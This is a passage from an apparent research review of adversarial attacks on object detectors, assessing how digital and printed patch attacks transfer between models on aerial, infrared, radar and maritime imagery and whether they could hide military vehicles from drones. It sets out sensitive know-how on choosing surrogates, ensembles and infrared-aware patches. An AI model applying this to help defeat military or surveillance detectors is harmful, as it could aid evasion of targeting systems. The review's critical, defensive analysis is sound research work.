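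| Target | mAP without attack | Best earlier transfer attack in the comparison | AugTrans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 32.6 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| DETR | 42.5 | 9.9 | 2.8 |
| DINO | not given in the comparison | 15.1 | 5.4 |

Pandey and colleagues present the results on DETR and DINO as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. But both targets share a ResNet-50 backbone with the surrogate, so the attack may have worked by distorting features common to all three. The result on YOLOv5s is more impressive because that model has a different backbone.

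The exact figures need some caution because the researchers ran each experiment once, and a separate comparison in the paper gives different figures, 5.8 for DETR and 6.8 for DINO. They also argue that the parts of the method work better together than separately, but the combined gain of 5.34 points is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, 6.2. Still, the very large losses agree with what Ding's group found two years earlier. Against COCO-trained detectors, a good transfer attack on digital images can now do nearly as much damage as a white-box attack.

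### The trouble with COCO

In almost every strong result above, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same COCO photographs, with the same 80 classes. These tests therefore can't show how much of the attacks' success comes from similar designs and how much from shared training photographs.

In a study cited by Bayer and colleagues, Staff and colleagues attacked detectors trained on separate sets of images. Their results suggest that attacks transfer better between two models the more their training data overlap. If that holds generally, the published figures overstate what an opponent could do with a surrogate model trained on none of the army's images.

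Pandey and colleagues used Faster R-CNN to compute perturbations on photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 classes. They report that these reduced the score of a COCO-trained YOLOv5s from 75% to nearly zero at the loosest overlap threshold. The Faster R-CNN had probably learned from COCO too, because its weights came from PyTorch's public collection, where the detectors are trained on COCO, which includes all 20 VOC classes. The test is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that the attack doesn't depend on the target's training data.

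An army's private images and new classes should make attacks transfer less well to its fine-tuned detector than to these targets. For example, a patch computed to suppress the "person" score may do little to a model that now recognises only vehicles. But the opponent may have the same model file that the army fine-tuned, whereas Bayer's and Ding's groups moved attacks between separately trained detectors. The experiments on classifiers suggest that having that file could help the opponent a great deal.

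Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned five public detectors and found that NumbOD still worked, but they assume the attacker has the target model. Their result doesn't show whether a perturbation computed on the original would fool the fine-tuned copy. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning a public YOLO on aerial photographs of vehicles, then attacking it with perturbations computed on three surrogates: the original model, the same design trained separately on COCO, and a different design trained on COCO. The difference in attack success between the first two would show how much the inherited weights help the attacker, and the difference between the last two would show how much knowing the design helps. A fourth surrogate, with the same design but trained on unrelated images, would show how much the attack's success depends on COCO.

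## Do attacks transfer on aerial, infrared and radar imagery?

A drone with an ordinary camera gives its detector images fairly similar to the COCO photographs the detector first learned from. Satellite, infrared and radar images are much less similar. The domain gap is the difference between the images a model learned from in pretraining and the images it processes in use. A wide gap should reduce the weaknesses a model inherits from the public model, because fine-tuning then has to change more of the public weights. Most tests on aerial, infrared or radar images don't measure this effect, because the surrogate and the target learned from the same images.

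### How military images differ from COCO

Military images often show objects from far away. An object's length in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance, so a tank that is 90 pixels long at 1,000 metres is 20 pixels long at 4,500 metres and covers a twentieth of the area. Under COCO's convention, an object is small if it covers fewer than 1,024 pixels, the area of a 32-by-32 square. At that size the wheels and hatches disappear, and the detector has to rely on the outline and its contrast with the ground. Seen from directly above, a truck is a rectangle that can point in any direction, while nearly all the trucks in COCO appear upright.

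An infrared camera used to spot vehicles records heat, with one number per pixel instead of three for red, green and blue. Developers often copy that number into all three colour channels to fit the input format of a public network. Suppose one filter in the network's first layer measures red minus green, and fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. It will give zero on every infrared image because the red and green values are equal. An attack that works through that filter on the public model would therefore have no effect on the infrared model, even though both models contain the same filter.

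So the gap can protect a fine-tuned model because training changes the inherited weights, and some of those that survive detect patterns that the new images don't contain. But two developers who train on the same infrared or radar images may give their models the same new weaknesses, for the reason Ilyas and colleagues gave for ordinary photographs. Attacks could then transfer between the models even if neither kept anything from the public model.

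### Military vehicles at long range

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), from the Dutch research institute TNO, tests a white-box attack on images of real military vehicles. The images come from a public US collection of videos of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, a pickup and an SUV. Each vehicle drove in a circle 100 metres across, at distances of 1,000 to 5,000 metres from the cameras, and the tests used the distances up to 4,500 metres.

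The detector was YOLOv3 with its public COCO weights. The researchers fine-tuned it for 50 passes with the backbone frozen and 50 more with every layer free to change. They then computed a single perturbation to add to every frame, limited to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and intended to make the detector find nothing. They call it a patch, although it covers the whole image.

The test of sensitivity to distance used a perturbation computed only on infrared videos from 1,500 metres and applied it at seven other distances. Average mAP, at the loosest overlap threshold, fell from 55 to 7. At 1,000 metres, mAP fell from 86 to 9, and at 2,500 metres it fell from 69 to 15. At 4,500 metres, the detector scored only 10 even without an attack. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The paper's abstract reports a median loss above 95% for this test, but the median calculated from the figures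 for the individual distances is 90%.

To test whether the attack depends on the type of vehicle, the researchers computed a perturbation using only the BMP-2 and the SUV, then applied it to the other seven vehicles. In daytime infrared, average mAP fell from 62 to 2. The attack was weaker in visible light, where average mAP fell from 70 to 19 and mAP for the eight-wheeled BTR-70 was still 41. The vehicles turned through every angle and moved across the frame, so the attack evidently works for many orientations and positions, though the researchers did not measure the effect of either separately.

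The attack did much more damage when the limit on the change was higher. In a preliminary infrared test, the detector scored 59 without an attack, 39 with a limit of 4, 16 with a limit of 6 and 3 with a limit of 8. At a limit of 8, the share of vehicles it found fell from 70% to 4%.

These results show that fine-tuning on military images does not make a detector robust against an attacker who has the finished model. They do not show that the pattern could be reproduced on a vehicle, because the perturbation has three separate colour channels, although the images are grey, and no physical object could produce that in a single-channel camera.

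Van Lier and colleagues also ran a test closer to the army's problem. They had fine-tuned three detectors from the same COCO weights, one for daytime infrared, one for night-time infrared and one for visible light. They applied the perturbation made for each detector to the other two. The table gives the average loss of mAP across vehicle types.

| Perturbation made for | Daytime infrared | Night-time infrared | Visible light |
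|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime infrared | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Night-time infrared | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

The three detectors shared a design, a starting file and a set of vehicles, and differed only in the images used for fine-tuning. Yet the attack lost more than half its strength between day and night images from the same kind of camera. The perturbation made for visible light did almost nothing in infrared, while the two made for infrared kept between a fifth and a third of their effect in visible light. In the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier, attacks also transferred poorly between two networks fine-tuned from the same model, but attacks made on that original model transferred well to them. Van Lier's group did not test attacks made on the starting model. The images also changed along with the detector, so the table can't show which change weakened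 the attack.

### Ships, with the training data varied

In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) varied the training data, using three public collections of ship pictures taken by ordinary cameras. ABOships-PLUS, filmed from a sightseeing boat, has mostly small and medium-sized vessels. SeaShips has mostly large ones, and SMD-Plus, from Singapore, has a mixture. To combine the collections, they merged all classes into one, "maritime object".

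They took six public YOLO models, two each from YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, and retrained each on every combination of the three collections, which gave 42 detectors. They then used each detector as the surrogate for attacking all 42, including itself, making 1,764 attacks in total. The attack, with the usual limit of 8, is designed to make the detector report ships that aren't there.

On average the attacks did little damage. Those made with the best surrogates, from YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, lowered mAP by about 11% of its original value, and those made with the weakest, a reduced version of YOLOv3, by about 9%. The next table covers the surrogates trained on a single collection. Its first and last columns of figures come from the paper. The middle column follows from them, because each surrogate was tested against 24 targets whose training data included its collection and 18 whose training data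 did not.

| Surrogate trained on | Loss of mAP, all targets | Targets that shared its data | Targets that shared none |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOships-PLUS | 13.5% | 21.9% | 2.2% |
| SeaShips | 5.7% | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| SMD-Plus | 9.1% | 10.3% | 7.4% |

Averaged over the three rows, the loss is about 12% with shared data and 5% without. This agrees with *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors* (Staff, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which earlier found that attacks transfer better when training sets overlap more. But the true effect is probably smaller than these averages suggest. One of every 24 targets in the shared column is the surrogate itself, and a white-box loss of, say, 80% would raise that column's average by about 3 points. The shared column also contains more detectors trained on ABOships-PLUS, which were easier to attack in general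 because the ships in that dataset are small and blend into the background. For SeaShips, shared data didn't help the attacks at all.

When the surrogate and target shared no training data, the surrogate's YOLO version made no significant difference, and more training data didn't help the attacker. Surrogates trained on all three collections did better than those trained on one, but they always shared data with the target.

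The 5% loss may understate how useful transfer attacks are to an opponent without the army's photographs. This type of attack may add false ships that the target model detects with low confidence, and mAP barely changes if the false boxes rank below the real ones. The attack also used none of the random transformations that made such a difference in Ding and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs.

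The study's data also allow the comparison this question needs, between attacks where the surrogate and target started from the same public weights and attacks where they did not, but the researchers did not make it. In 432 of the attacks, the surrogate and target had no ship pictures in common. In 72 of those, both were the same YOLO model, started from the same public file and retrained on different collections. In the other 360, they started from different files. Comparing these two groups would give a first estimate of how much shared starting weights help an attacker who lacks the army's photographs. The study's statistical tests mix the two groups because they sort attacks only by the surrogate's model and training data.

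### Pictures from above

Many newer attacks have been tested on satellite and aerial photographs, and the results depend heavily on the method. *AdvYOLO* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacked seven detectors, from YOLOv5 to YOLOv12, each with an accuracy above 87% on unaltered images. It used two public image collections. NWPU VHR-10 has ten kinds of object, such as aircraft and storage tanks, and HRSC2016 shows ships, including aircraft carriers and submarines, in six ports.

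A basic multi-step attack cut the mAP of the detector it was made on by nearly 99%, but cut that of a different YOLO model by less than 25%. Older YOLO models predict boxes by adjusting preset shapes called anchors, while newer ones don't use anchors. An attack made on YOLOv5 with its original anchor-based head transferred badly even to a version of YOLOv5 with an anchor-free head. The two versions have the same backbone design, so on these images sharing that design was not enough for the attack to transfer well.

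The researchers then built a surrogate, AdvYOLO, specifically for the attack. YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 differ mainly in one repeated building block. AdvYOLO runs all three versions of the block side by side and merges their outputs, so the attacker's gradient depends on all three. The attack also uses momentum, imitates small shifts of the image, and targets every candidate box instead of only those that remain after non-maximum suppression. The average loss of mAP across the target models was 67.5% on NWPU VHR-10 and 90.7% on HRSC2016.

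That is far better than 25%, but the test favours the attacker in three ways:

- Five of the seven targets come from the families whose blocks AdvYOLO contains. Only YOLOv9 and YOLOv12 are outsiders.
- The limit on the change was 20, two and a half times the usual 8. When the researchers lowered it to 10, the average loss on NWPU VHR-10 fell from about 68% to 38%.
- The surrogate and the targets apparently learned from the same collections, so the test leaves out the effect of private training data.

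An ordinary ensemble of YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 scored within one point of AdvYOLO. The special surrogate therefore mainly saves computing. An adversary could get most of the benefit by attacking several downloaded detectors at once, if it had suitable images to train them on.

Dai and colleagues found that the medium-sized YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 models were easier to attack than the small ones. This conflicts with the patch tests on everyday photographs, where the largest models of some YOLO versions resisted transferred patches best. They warn that their result comes from a single dataset.

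Patches have also transferred between closely related detectors. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense*, computed patches for YOLOv8 on MAR20, a public dataset of overhead aircraft images. The average success rate was about 79% against YOLOv8 models, and it stayed above 65% when patches made for one YOLOv8 variant were used against another. This suggests that an attack may still work when the attacker knows the YOLO generation but not the model size. The results provide no evidence about transfer to other detector families or to models trained on other data.

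### One patch for colour and heat

A military drone may carry both a colour camera and an infrared camera, and a pattern that hides a truck from one may not show up on the other. In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to fool both cameras with one printed patch. The patch relies on dark colours absorbing more sunlight than light ones and getting hotter. By their figures, black absorbs about 90% of sunlight and white about 20%, so a coloured pattern in the sun is also a pattern of warm and cool areas.

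Computing such a patch requires knowing how each colour will look to the infrared camera. The researchers photographed printed boards with visible-light and infrared cameras and trained a very small network to predict infrared brightness from colour. The attack pastes the colour patch into the visible image and the predicted infrared pattern into the infrared image. Because the small network is differentiable, the attacker can calculate how changes to the patch's colours affect the infrared detector's loss.

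The targets were YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN. The researchers started from each model's official public weights and fine-tuned it on the same two sets of drone images, DroneVehicle and their own MSDrone. Each model then had an mAP above 90 on DroneVehicle. The patch covered up to 30% of each vehicle. Attack success is the percentage drop in the number of objects the detector reports. White-box success ranged from 57.5% for YOLOv8 to 70.4% for YOLOv3.

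The paper's description of its transfer results does not make clear which detector in each pair was the surrogate. This matters little, because the two directions give similar results:

| Pair of detectors | Transfer success in the two directions |
|---|---|
| YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 | 54.0% and 57.4% |
| YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 | 45.2% and 46.0% |
| YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN | 51.5% and 52.5% |
| YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 | 48.4% and 49.0% |
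| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 54.0% and 54.7% |
| YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN | 46.2% and 47.5% |

The transferred patches averaged about 50%, compared with 64% for the white-box attacks, so they kept nearly four-fifths of their effect. Random patches reached only 2% to 11%, so covering part of the vehicle explains little of that effect. Faster R-CNN was no less vulnerable than the YOLO models, despite its different design.

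These attacks transferred much better than the ones van Lier's group tested between three detectors that shared a design and a starting file but were fine-tuned on different images. The detectors here had different designs and starting files but were fine-tuned on the same images. The attacks and measures differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast again suggests that an army's private images protect it more than an unusual choice of detector would.

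To work in infrared, a patch has to be designed for it from the start. When Long and colleagues left out the step that predicts infrared brightness, the patch's infrared success rate against YOLOv5 on MSDrone fell from 73.8% to 20.7%. An adversary who designed a patch using only a public model trained on colour images would probably get a result closer to 20.7%. The method also depends on sunlight, because colour matters in their heat equation only through the sunlight it absorbs. The pattern should therefore fade as the board cools at night, when infrared cameras are most useful.

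### Radar

A synthetic aperture radar sends radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and records the echoes. A computer combines the echoes from many points along the path to produce an image as detailed as one from an antenna as long as that stretch of the path. The radar works at night and through cloud. Each pixel's brightness depends on how strongly the surface reflects the pulse back, so a ship's metal corners appear as bright points and calm water is nearly black. The images are grey and have little of the fine texture that networks trained on ImageNet rely on.

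Ordinary paint hardly changes a radar echo, so an attacker has to change the signal in another way. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) propose a patch that weakens a ship's echo. It subtracts a computed pattern δ from the image x within the ship's area, whereas a normal patch replaces the pixels under it. The optimisation holds the average strength of δ at a fixed fraction of the ship's average brightness, which makes the change less obvious. The researchers suggest that a jamming signal could produce the same effect, but they only altered images and did not transmit a signal.

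The test used a public collection of about 40,000 ships in small radar images and a patch made on YOLOv5-M, a medium-sized model. At the loosest overlap threshold, the model's mAP fell from 97.9 to 37.2. That fall overstates how well the patch hides ships, because mAP also drops when the detector draws false boxes. These rose from about one in every 23 images to one per image. The share of ships missed rose from 4% to 41%, so the detector still found most of them.

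Three earlier kinds of patch were less effective, and the best of them lowered mAP to 64.0. But the researchers placed those patches at random and put their own directly on the ships. They also did not test dimming the ships by the same amount without a pattern. That alone might cause a detector that looks for bright points on dark water to miss a ship, so it's unclear how much the computed pattern adds.

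To test transfer, they ran the altered images through two larger YOLOv5 models and three sizes of YOLOv11. They report that the attack carried over to all five, but they show the results only in a chart without exact figures. All the detectors seem to have been trained on the same ship dataset.

Attacks can transfer between radar classifiers. *MAS-PD* describes an attack developed on vision transformers and tested on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. At each step, the attack ignores a random selection of the squares into which the transformer cuts the image, so that it depends less on one particular network. It succeeded 68.8% of the time on average against vision transformers and 67.1% against convolutional networks. Four older attacks stayed below 50% against vision transformers and below 40% against convolutional networks. Transfer between such different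 designs, on images so unlike those in ImageNet, suggests that networks can learn common weaknesses from the radar images themselves. An army that followed Ultralytics' advice and trained its radar model from scratch could therefore still have these weaknesses, even without using public weights.

But an opponent rarely has real images from the army's own radar. It can simulate them from a three-dimensional model of a tank, train a surrogate on the simulations, and hope that attacks made on the surrogate also work on a target trained on measured images. Researchers call this the synthetic-to-measured problem, and it resembles the military case more closely than most of the tests above. *Enhancing SAR ATR Systems Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025) fine-tunes the surrogate on an artificial dataset with an even distribution and smooths the boundaries between its classes. It then changes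 parts of the surrogate's design, such as the shortcuts that let signals skip layers, without changing the weights. The paper reports that this significantly improves transfer for a range of attacks. Attacks made on ordinary surrogates trained on simulations probably transfer less well, since researchers need special methods for the problem.

### What the public datasets leave out

None of these studies computed an attack on an unmodified public model and then tried it on a version fine-tuned for aerial, infrared or radar images. An opponent would need only the downloaded public model to prepare such an attack. Van Lier's group had the COCO weights, three fine-tuned detectors and the videos, which is everything the test requires. Evidence from classifiers indicates that the parent model is the best surrogate, but this has not been tested on the images where the domain gap is widest.

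The datasets are also easier than battlefield imagery. TNO's videos show nine vehicles without rain or haze, and the detector was trained and tested on frames from the same videos. DroneVehicle shows mostly vehicles of similar size from similar heights, so Long and colleagues collected their own pictures. The ship datasets have many vessels in plain view. A vehicle under a net, half behind a wall or next to a burnt-out wreck may already be close to the detector's confidence threshold, so a weaker attack might hide it. But the same clutter could also cover or distort the attack pattern.

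An army's own images would differ from the public ones in ways that outsiders can't measure, including the camera, altitude, season and labels. Differences of this kind weakened transferred attacks considerably in the maritime and TNO tests. But an opponent can fly a similar camera over its own vehicles, at the heights the army's drones use, and fine-tune the same public detector on those images. No published test has measured how much of the attacks' lost effectiveness this would restore.

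## Do transferred attacks survive printing, distance and motion?

To hide a truck from a drone, a driver has to put the pattern on a sheet or in paint, because the driver can't edit the drone's images. The drone's camera then has to record the pattern clearly enough for the network to respond. A transferred physical attack therefore has to work even though the target model differs from the surrogate and the camera's picture differs from the computed pattern.

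In the earlier formula for transfer, a change δ to the image raises the target's loss by about δ · g_T. When the pattern is printed, ink, sunlight, haze, the lens and the sensor all alter δ before it reaches the model. Suppose the pattern brightens one spot by 1 and darkens the spot beside it by 1, and the target's gradient there is (3, −4). The loss then rises by about 7. From further away, both spots fall on a single camera pixel, which records the average of the two changes, which is zero, so the gain disappears even if the surrogate matches the target perfectly.

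### Computing a pattern for a camera

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) recounts an early physical test in which Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that the attack had weakened. Lu and colleagues also found weaker attacks at different angles and distances. Athalye and colleagues then proposed expectation over transformation, a method that computes a pattern to work on average across many simulated views instead of on one fixed image.

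Du and colleagues used this approach to hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector in overhead images. As in the Fraunhofer patch tests, a program pastes the pattern onto photographs with random changes and adjusts it to lower the detector's highest score. Du's team varied size, rotation (by up to 20 degrees), brightness, contrast and noise. They used the objectness score, which estimates whether a box contains any object. A pattern that works from only one angle lowers the score little overall, because most of the simulated views show it from another.

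To keep the pattern printable, one penalty discourages colours that a printer can't reproduce, and another discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the second penalty in a digital test with strips placed around cars. Without it, the strips lowered objectness scores by 33% on average. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to 81%, but a very strong one, which left an almost uniform colour, achieved only 47%. Smoothness probably helped even without printing because the simulation also shrinks the pattern.

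It is unclear whether simulating weather during optimisation makes the patterns more effective. Du and colleagues added artificial rain, fog, snow and autumn leaves, and the resulting patterns lowered the detector's scores less than patterns optimised without them, even in simulated bad weather. Woo and Lee reached the same conclusion, but in all six of their comparisons the patterns optimised with weather left the detector with a lower mAP, which means a stronger attack. For a sheet on the roof, for example, the mAP was 4.1 instead of 6.0.

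### RAND's Jeep

The 2022 RAND report also describes a field test. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open desert while a professional photographer filmed it from a drone flying at up to 400 ft (122 metres). They attached one or more printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route.

The researchers attacked three Faster R-CNN detectors, which they had trained on xView (a public collection of satellite images), overhead photographs of cars, and RAND's own drone footage of a Humvee, respectively. They made the patches with a method published in 2019, adapted the patches to changes of scale, and assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of each detector. When they added the patches digitally to images from the detectors' own datasets, detection fell to nearly zero for all three.

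The printed patches had much less effect. It depended heavily on the drone's height and stopped above about 100 ft (30 metres), where the camera could no longer distinguish the pattern clearly. Even at 100 ft, the published example frames show that the detector still found the Jeep but marked it as two separate objects. The report describes these results in words and pictures but gives no detection rates for the physical tests.

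Since this attacker had every advantage, a transferred patch of the same size, filmed with the same camera from the same height, would presumably have failed too. Transferred patches can sometimes outperform those made with full knowledge of the target, as in the Fraunhofer tests, where patches made using other detectors degraded YOLO-NAS's performance more than patches made using YOLO-NAS itself. But above 100 ft, the attack was limited because the camera lost detail that a better surrogate can't restore.

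Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take patches the size of football fields, which would suit only targets that rarely move. Their one small test is a poor guide at that range, because a patch's effect depends on how many camera pixels it covers, and height is only a rough substitute for that. A drone at 400 ft with a lens four times as long gets about the same view as RAND's drone at 100 ft. With RAND's lens, a patch would have to be about 8,000 times as wide at 250 km as at 100 ft, but nobody would use that lens at 250 km. An aircraft that can recognise a Jeep from that far away must have many pixels on the Jeep, and some of them would show the patch.

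A narrower version of RAND's finding is easier to defend. There can be a range of distances at which a detector still finds a vehicle but the patch on it has no effect, because the details of the patch's pattern are smaller than the vehicle and become unreadable first as it shrinks in the image. The width of that range depends on the patch, the lens and the detector.

The detectors were also poorly suited to the test. Two were trained on satellite images of towns, none had a class for Jeeps, and the xView model often classified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. The test used one vehicle at one site with early patches, and the researchers did not report filming the Jeep with plain sheets for comparison.

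An attack drone, unlike a surveillance aircraft, eventually comes close enough to see the pattern. But at 100 km/h it covers the last 100 ft in about a second, and by then it has probably chosen its target.

### Cars from 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues got stronger results from greater heights, filming from a tenth-floor balcony at 40 metres (about 130 ft) and a drone at 60 metres (about 200 ft). Their detector had a similar history to the army's truck-spotter. They started with public COCO weights and fine-tuned them on about 20,000 overhead images of cars. The attack was white-box and used 780 photographs of the test street and 500 of the test car park, taken from the same heights as in the test. An opponent who doesn't know where a drone will fly can't collect matching photographs in advance.

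The roof patch was about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The alternative was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide. The next table gives the car's average objectness score with a pattern as a share of its score without one.

| Scene and pattern | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof patch, parked in sun | 25% | 29% | not tested |
| Street, roof patch, parked in shade | 26% | 20% | not tested |
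| Street, roof patch, moving | 34% | 29% | not tested |
| Street, strips on the ground, parked in sun | 43% | 75% | not tested |
| Car park, roof patch, parked | 51% (sun) | 75% (sun) | 21% (shade) |

A patch can lower a car's score without hiding it from the detector, which in this study reported boxes with scores of at least 0.5. If an unpatched car scores 0.9, a reduction to 34% of that score leaves about 0.31, which hides the car, but a reduction to 75% leaves about 0.68, which does not. On average, the white car in the car park would still have been detected.

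Motion made little difference on the street, but the comparison is rough because the moving cars passed through both sun and shade. The pattern's placement mattered more. In the digital test, the strips lowered scores by 81% and the roof patch by 71%, but on the street the strips did worse, so an opponent relying on the digital test would have chosen the less effective design. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in position, changes of viewpoint and partial obstruction disturb the relationship between the car and the strips, while a sheet on the roof moves with the car.

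The physical test also lacked a random pattern for comparison. In the digital test, random roof patches lowered scores by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park. The printed patches lowered scores by 66% to 80% on the street, which suggests that the computed pattern caused much of the drop there. In the car park, they lowered scores by only 49% for the grey car and 25% for the white one, so any busy pattern covering the roof might have lowered them as much.

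The June 2026 paper by Woo and Lee contains no independent field measurements. The caption of its table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, and the scores and frame counts match theirs exactly, so the two papers count as one field test. The "transfer" in Woo and Lee's title means transfer from a computer to the physical world, against the same YOLOv3 detector, so their paper provides no evidence about unseen models.

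Its digital results do appear to be new, and they again show how much a control matters. The detector's mAP on unaltered street images was 56.2. A computed roof patch lowered it to 6.0, but a random patch caused nearly three-quarters of that drop, lowering it to 20.0.

### People at close range

Tests on pedestrian detection address transfer to unseen models more directly, but at distances that matter little for drones. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (April 2026) describes a patch that simultaneously attacks the detector's confidence, the position of its bounding boxes, and the step that removes duplicate boxes. The method also varies brightness, noise and viewpoint while computing the patch.

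In its digital tests on INRIA photographs, detectors' scores after an attack ranged from 0.08 to about 44, where 100 is the detector's output without a patch. The lowest scores are all in the YOLOv2 column, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that column shows the detector used to make the patch or the one under attack. YOLOv2 was therefore either an excellent surrogate for making patches that fool other detectors or an easy target for patches made on them.

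For the physical trials, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 cm square and stood 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from the camera, either facing it or turned 30 degrees to one side. The researchers ran 20 trials for each combination. They report high success rates, especially at 1 and 1.5 metres, but give the rates only in a chart. Their description of the trials doesn't name the detector, so the trials can't show whether a printed patch fooled a model other than its surrogate. They also provide little evidence about the effect of distance, because with the same lens, a patch would have to be almost 5 metres wide to look as large from 100 ft as this one did from 1.5 metres.

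Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a longer approach in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. They also used a stricter measure of digital success, under which a person counts as hidden only if no detection box overlaps them. An image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden.

Transfer can look much weaker under the stricter measure. T-SEA, an earlier attack made on YOLOv2, lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 53, while a random patch left it at 83. But T-SEA hid someone in only 26% of images, compared with 23% for the random patch. Most of its apparent success came from detection boxes that had shifted or broken into pieces. The attack by Cao and colleagues hid someone in 47% of images on the same pair of models.

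They also found that patches computed on small photographs lost much of their effect on larger road images, where people occupy less of the frame. They therefore placed half of the training photographs on a much larger blank canvas to make the people relatively smaller. In digital tests, this change and a new way of scoring boxes during the attack together raised the success of patches made on YOLOv2 from 36% to 48% on road images, averaged over seven unseen detectors.

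In the physical test, a person stood in the road with the patch on an A4 sheet on their chest while a phone filmed them from a car approaching from 20 metres at about 7 km/h. The YOLOv4-tiny detector found the person reliably when the sheet was blank. With the new patch, it missed them for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, from about 4 metres away until the car reached them. Three older patches caused gaps in detection of only 0.17 to 0.40 seconds.

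The street test may have measured physical transfer from YOLOv2 to YOLOv4-tiny. Cao and colleagues made all four patches on YOLOv2 for the digital comparison, but they don't identify the surrogate for the patches they printed. If they printed the same patches, the digital results were again a poor guide to physical performance. The new patch hid someone from YOLOv4-tiny in 51% of digital images, compared with 44% for T-SEA, but on the street its longest gap in detection was nearly eight times as long as T-SEA's.

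| Physical test | Pattern and distance | Model under attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Sheets on and near a Jeep, up to 122 m | The model the patch was made on | No effect above about 30 m |
| Du and colleagues | Poster-sized sheet on a roof, 40 and 60 m | The model the patch was made on | Average score 25% to 80% lower |
| Cao and colleagues | A4 sheet on a chest, 20 m to contact | YOLOv4-tiny, surrogate not identified | Missed for 2.3 seconds, at under about 4 m |
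| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches* | 24 cm sheet on a person, 0.5 to 1.5 m | Not named | High success, shown only in a chart |

None of the four tests gives a clear physical result on an identified model that the attacker had no access to. The evidence for transfer comes mostly from digital tests, and the evidence that printed patterns work at any distance comes from white-box tests. An opponent would need a printed pattern that works at a distance and also transfers to a detector that an army has fine-tuned on its own images.

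### Thirty chances a second

A drone also films a vehicle over many frames. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at 30 frames a second, a detector would still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds under an attack that works on 99% of frames. They think that would be enough for a well-designed program to follow the vehicle. At the same frame rate, an attack that works on 60% of frames would allow twelve detections a second.

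The calculation assumes that an attack's success in each frame is independent of its success in the others, as the RAND report acknowledges in a note. If so, even the 99% attack has only a 5% chance of hiding a truck for ten seconds. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. In the test by Cao and colleagues, the car moved about 6 cm between frames, so the angle, distance and light hardly changed, and a patch that worked in one frame was likely to work in the next. If an attack worked on a random 60% of frames, the chance that the detector would miss its target in every one of 69 particular frames in a row would be far below one in a trillion.

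An average success rate doesn't show how long a vehicle stays hidden. Over 1,000 seconds, an attack that works 99% of the time might allow a brief detection every few seconds, or it might leave the truck visible for a single ten-second stretch. If an attack works 60% of the time, a ten-second pass could contain scattered missed detections that a tracking program easily fills in, or a single six-second gap in detection. The longest gap and when it occurs are more informative to an opponent than the average.

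The number of chances to detect the truck also depends on the drone. If its computer can process only five frames a second, the 99% attack leaves one detection every 20 seconds on average, even if the frames are independent. Isolated detections are less useful to the defender if the software requires several in a row before it alerts anyone, but a drone that remembers where it last saw a truck may not lose it during a short gap. A surveillance drone that circles for ten minutes gets far more chances, from more angles, than an attack drone that chooses a target in a few seconds. Another kind of sensor might find a truck that the camera has missed.

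### Use in combat

The plastic sheeting that defenders put around propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia was improvised, and no report says that anyone used a model to compute its shape or pattern.

No public report has confirmed that anyone has used a pattern computed on one model to fool another in combat. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an army with a working pattern would want to keep it secret, and the other side might not notice it. If a drone flies past a painted truck, its operators may never learn that the truck was there. Even if they do, haze, distance or an ordinary detection error could explain the miss.

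## Does buying a closed commercial model protect against transfer?

An army that doesn't want to use a model its opponent can also download could buy one from a company that keeps the weights, training data and often the design secret. The opponent then can't develop attacks on the exact file the drone's model started from, which the experiments on classifiers suggest would be the best surrogate. It can still develop attacks on other public models and hope they also work on the drone's.

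Whether a closed model protects against transfer depends on what it has in common with public ones. The supplier may have started from a public backbone to avoid the expense of pretraining, and the customer may never find out. The supplier may also have trained the model on ImageNet or COCO, alone or mixed with its own pictures. Even a model built without public backbones or datasets may have learned many of the same faint patterns as public models.

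If the supplier of a commercial model also sells an online service, the opponent can open an account, send in altered pictures and keep the ones that work, which they couldn't do with a private model. This makes Katzir and Elovici's objection, that an attacker can't tell in advance which attacks will transfer, much weaker. How much the testing helps the opponent depends on how closely the online service resembles the version on the drone.

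### The test on Clarifai

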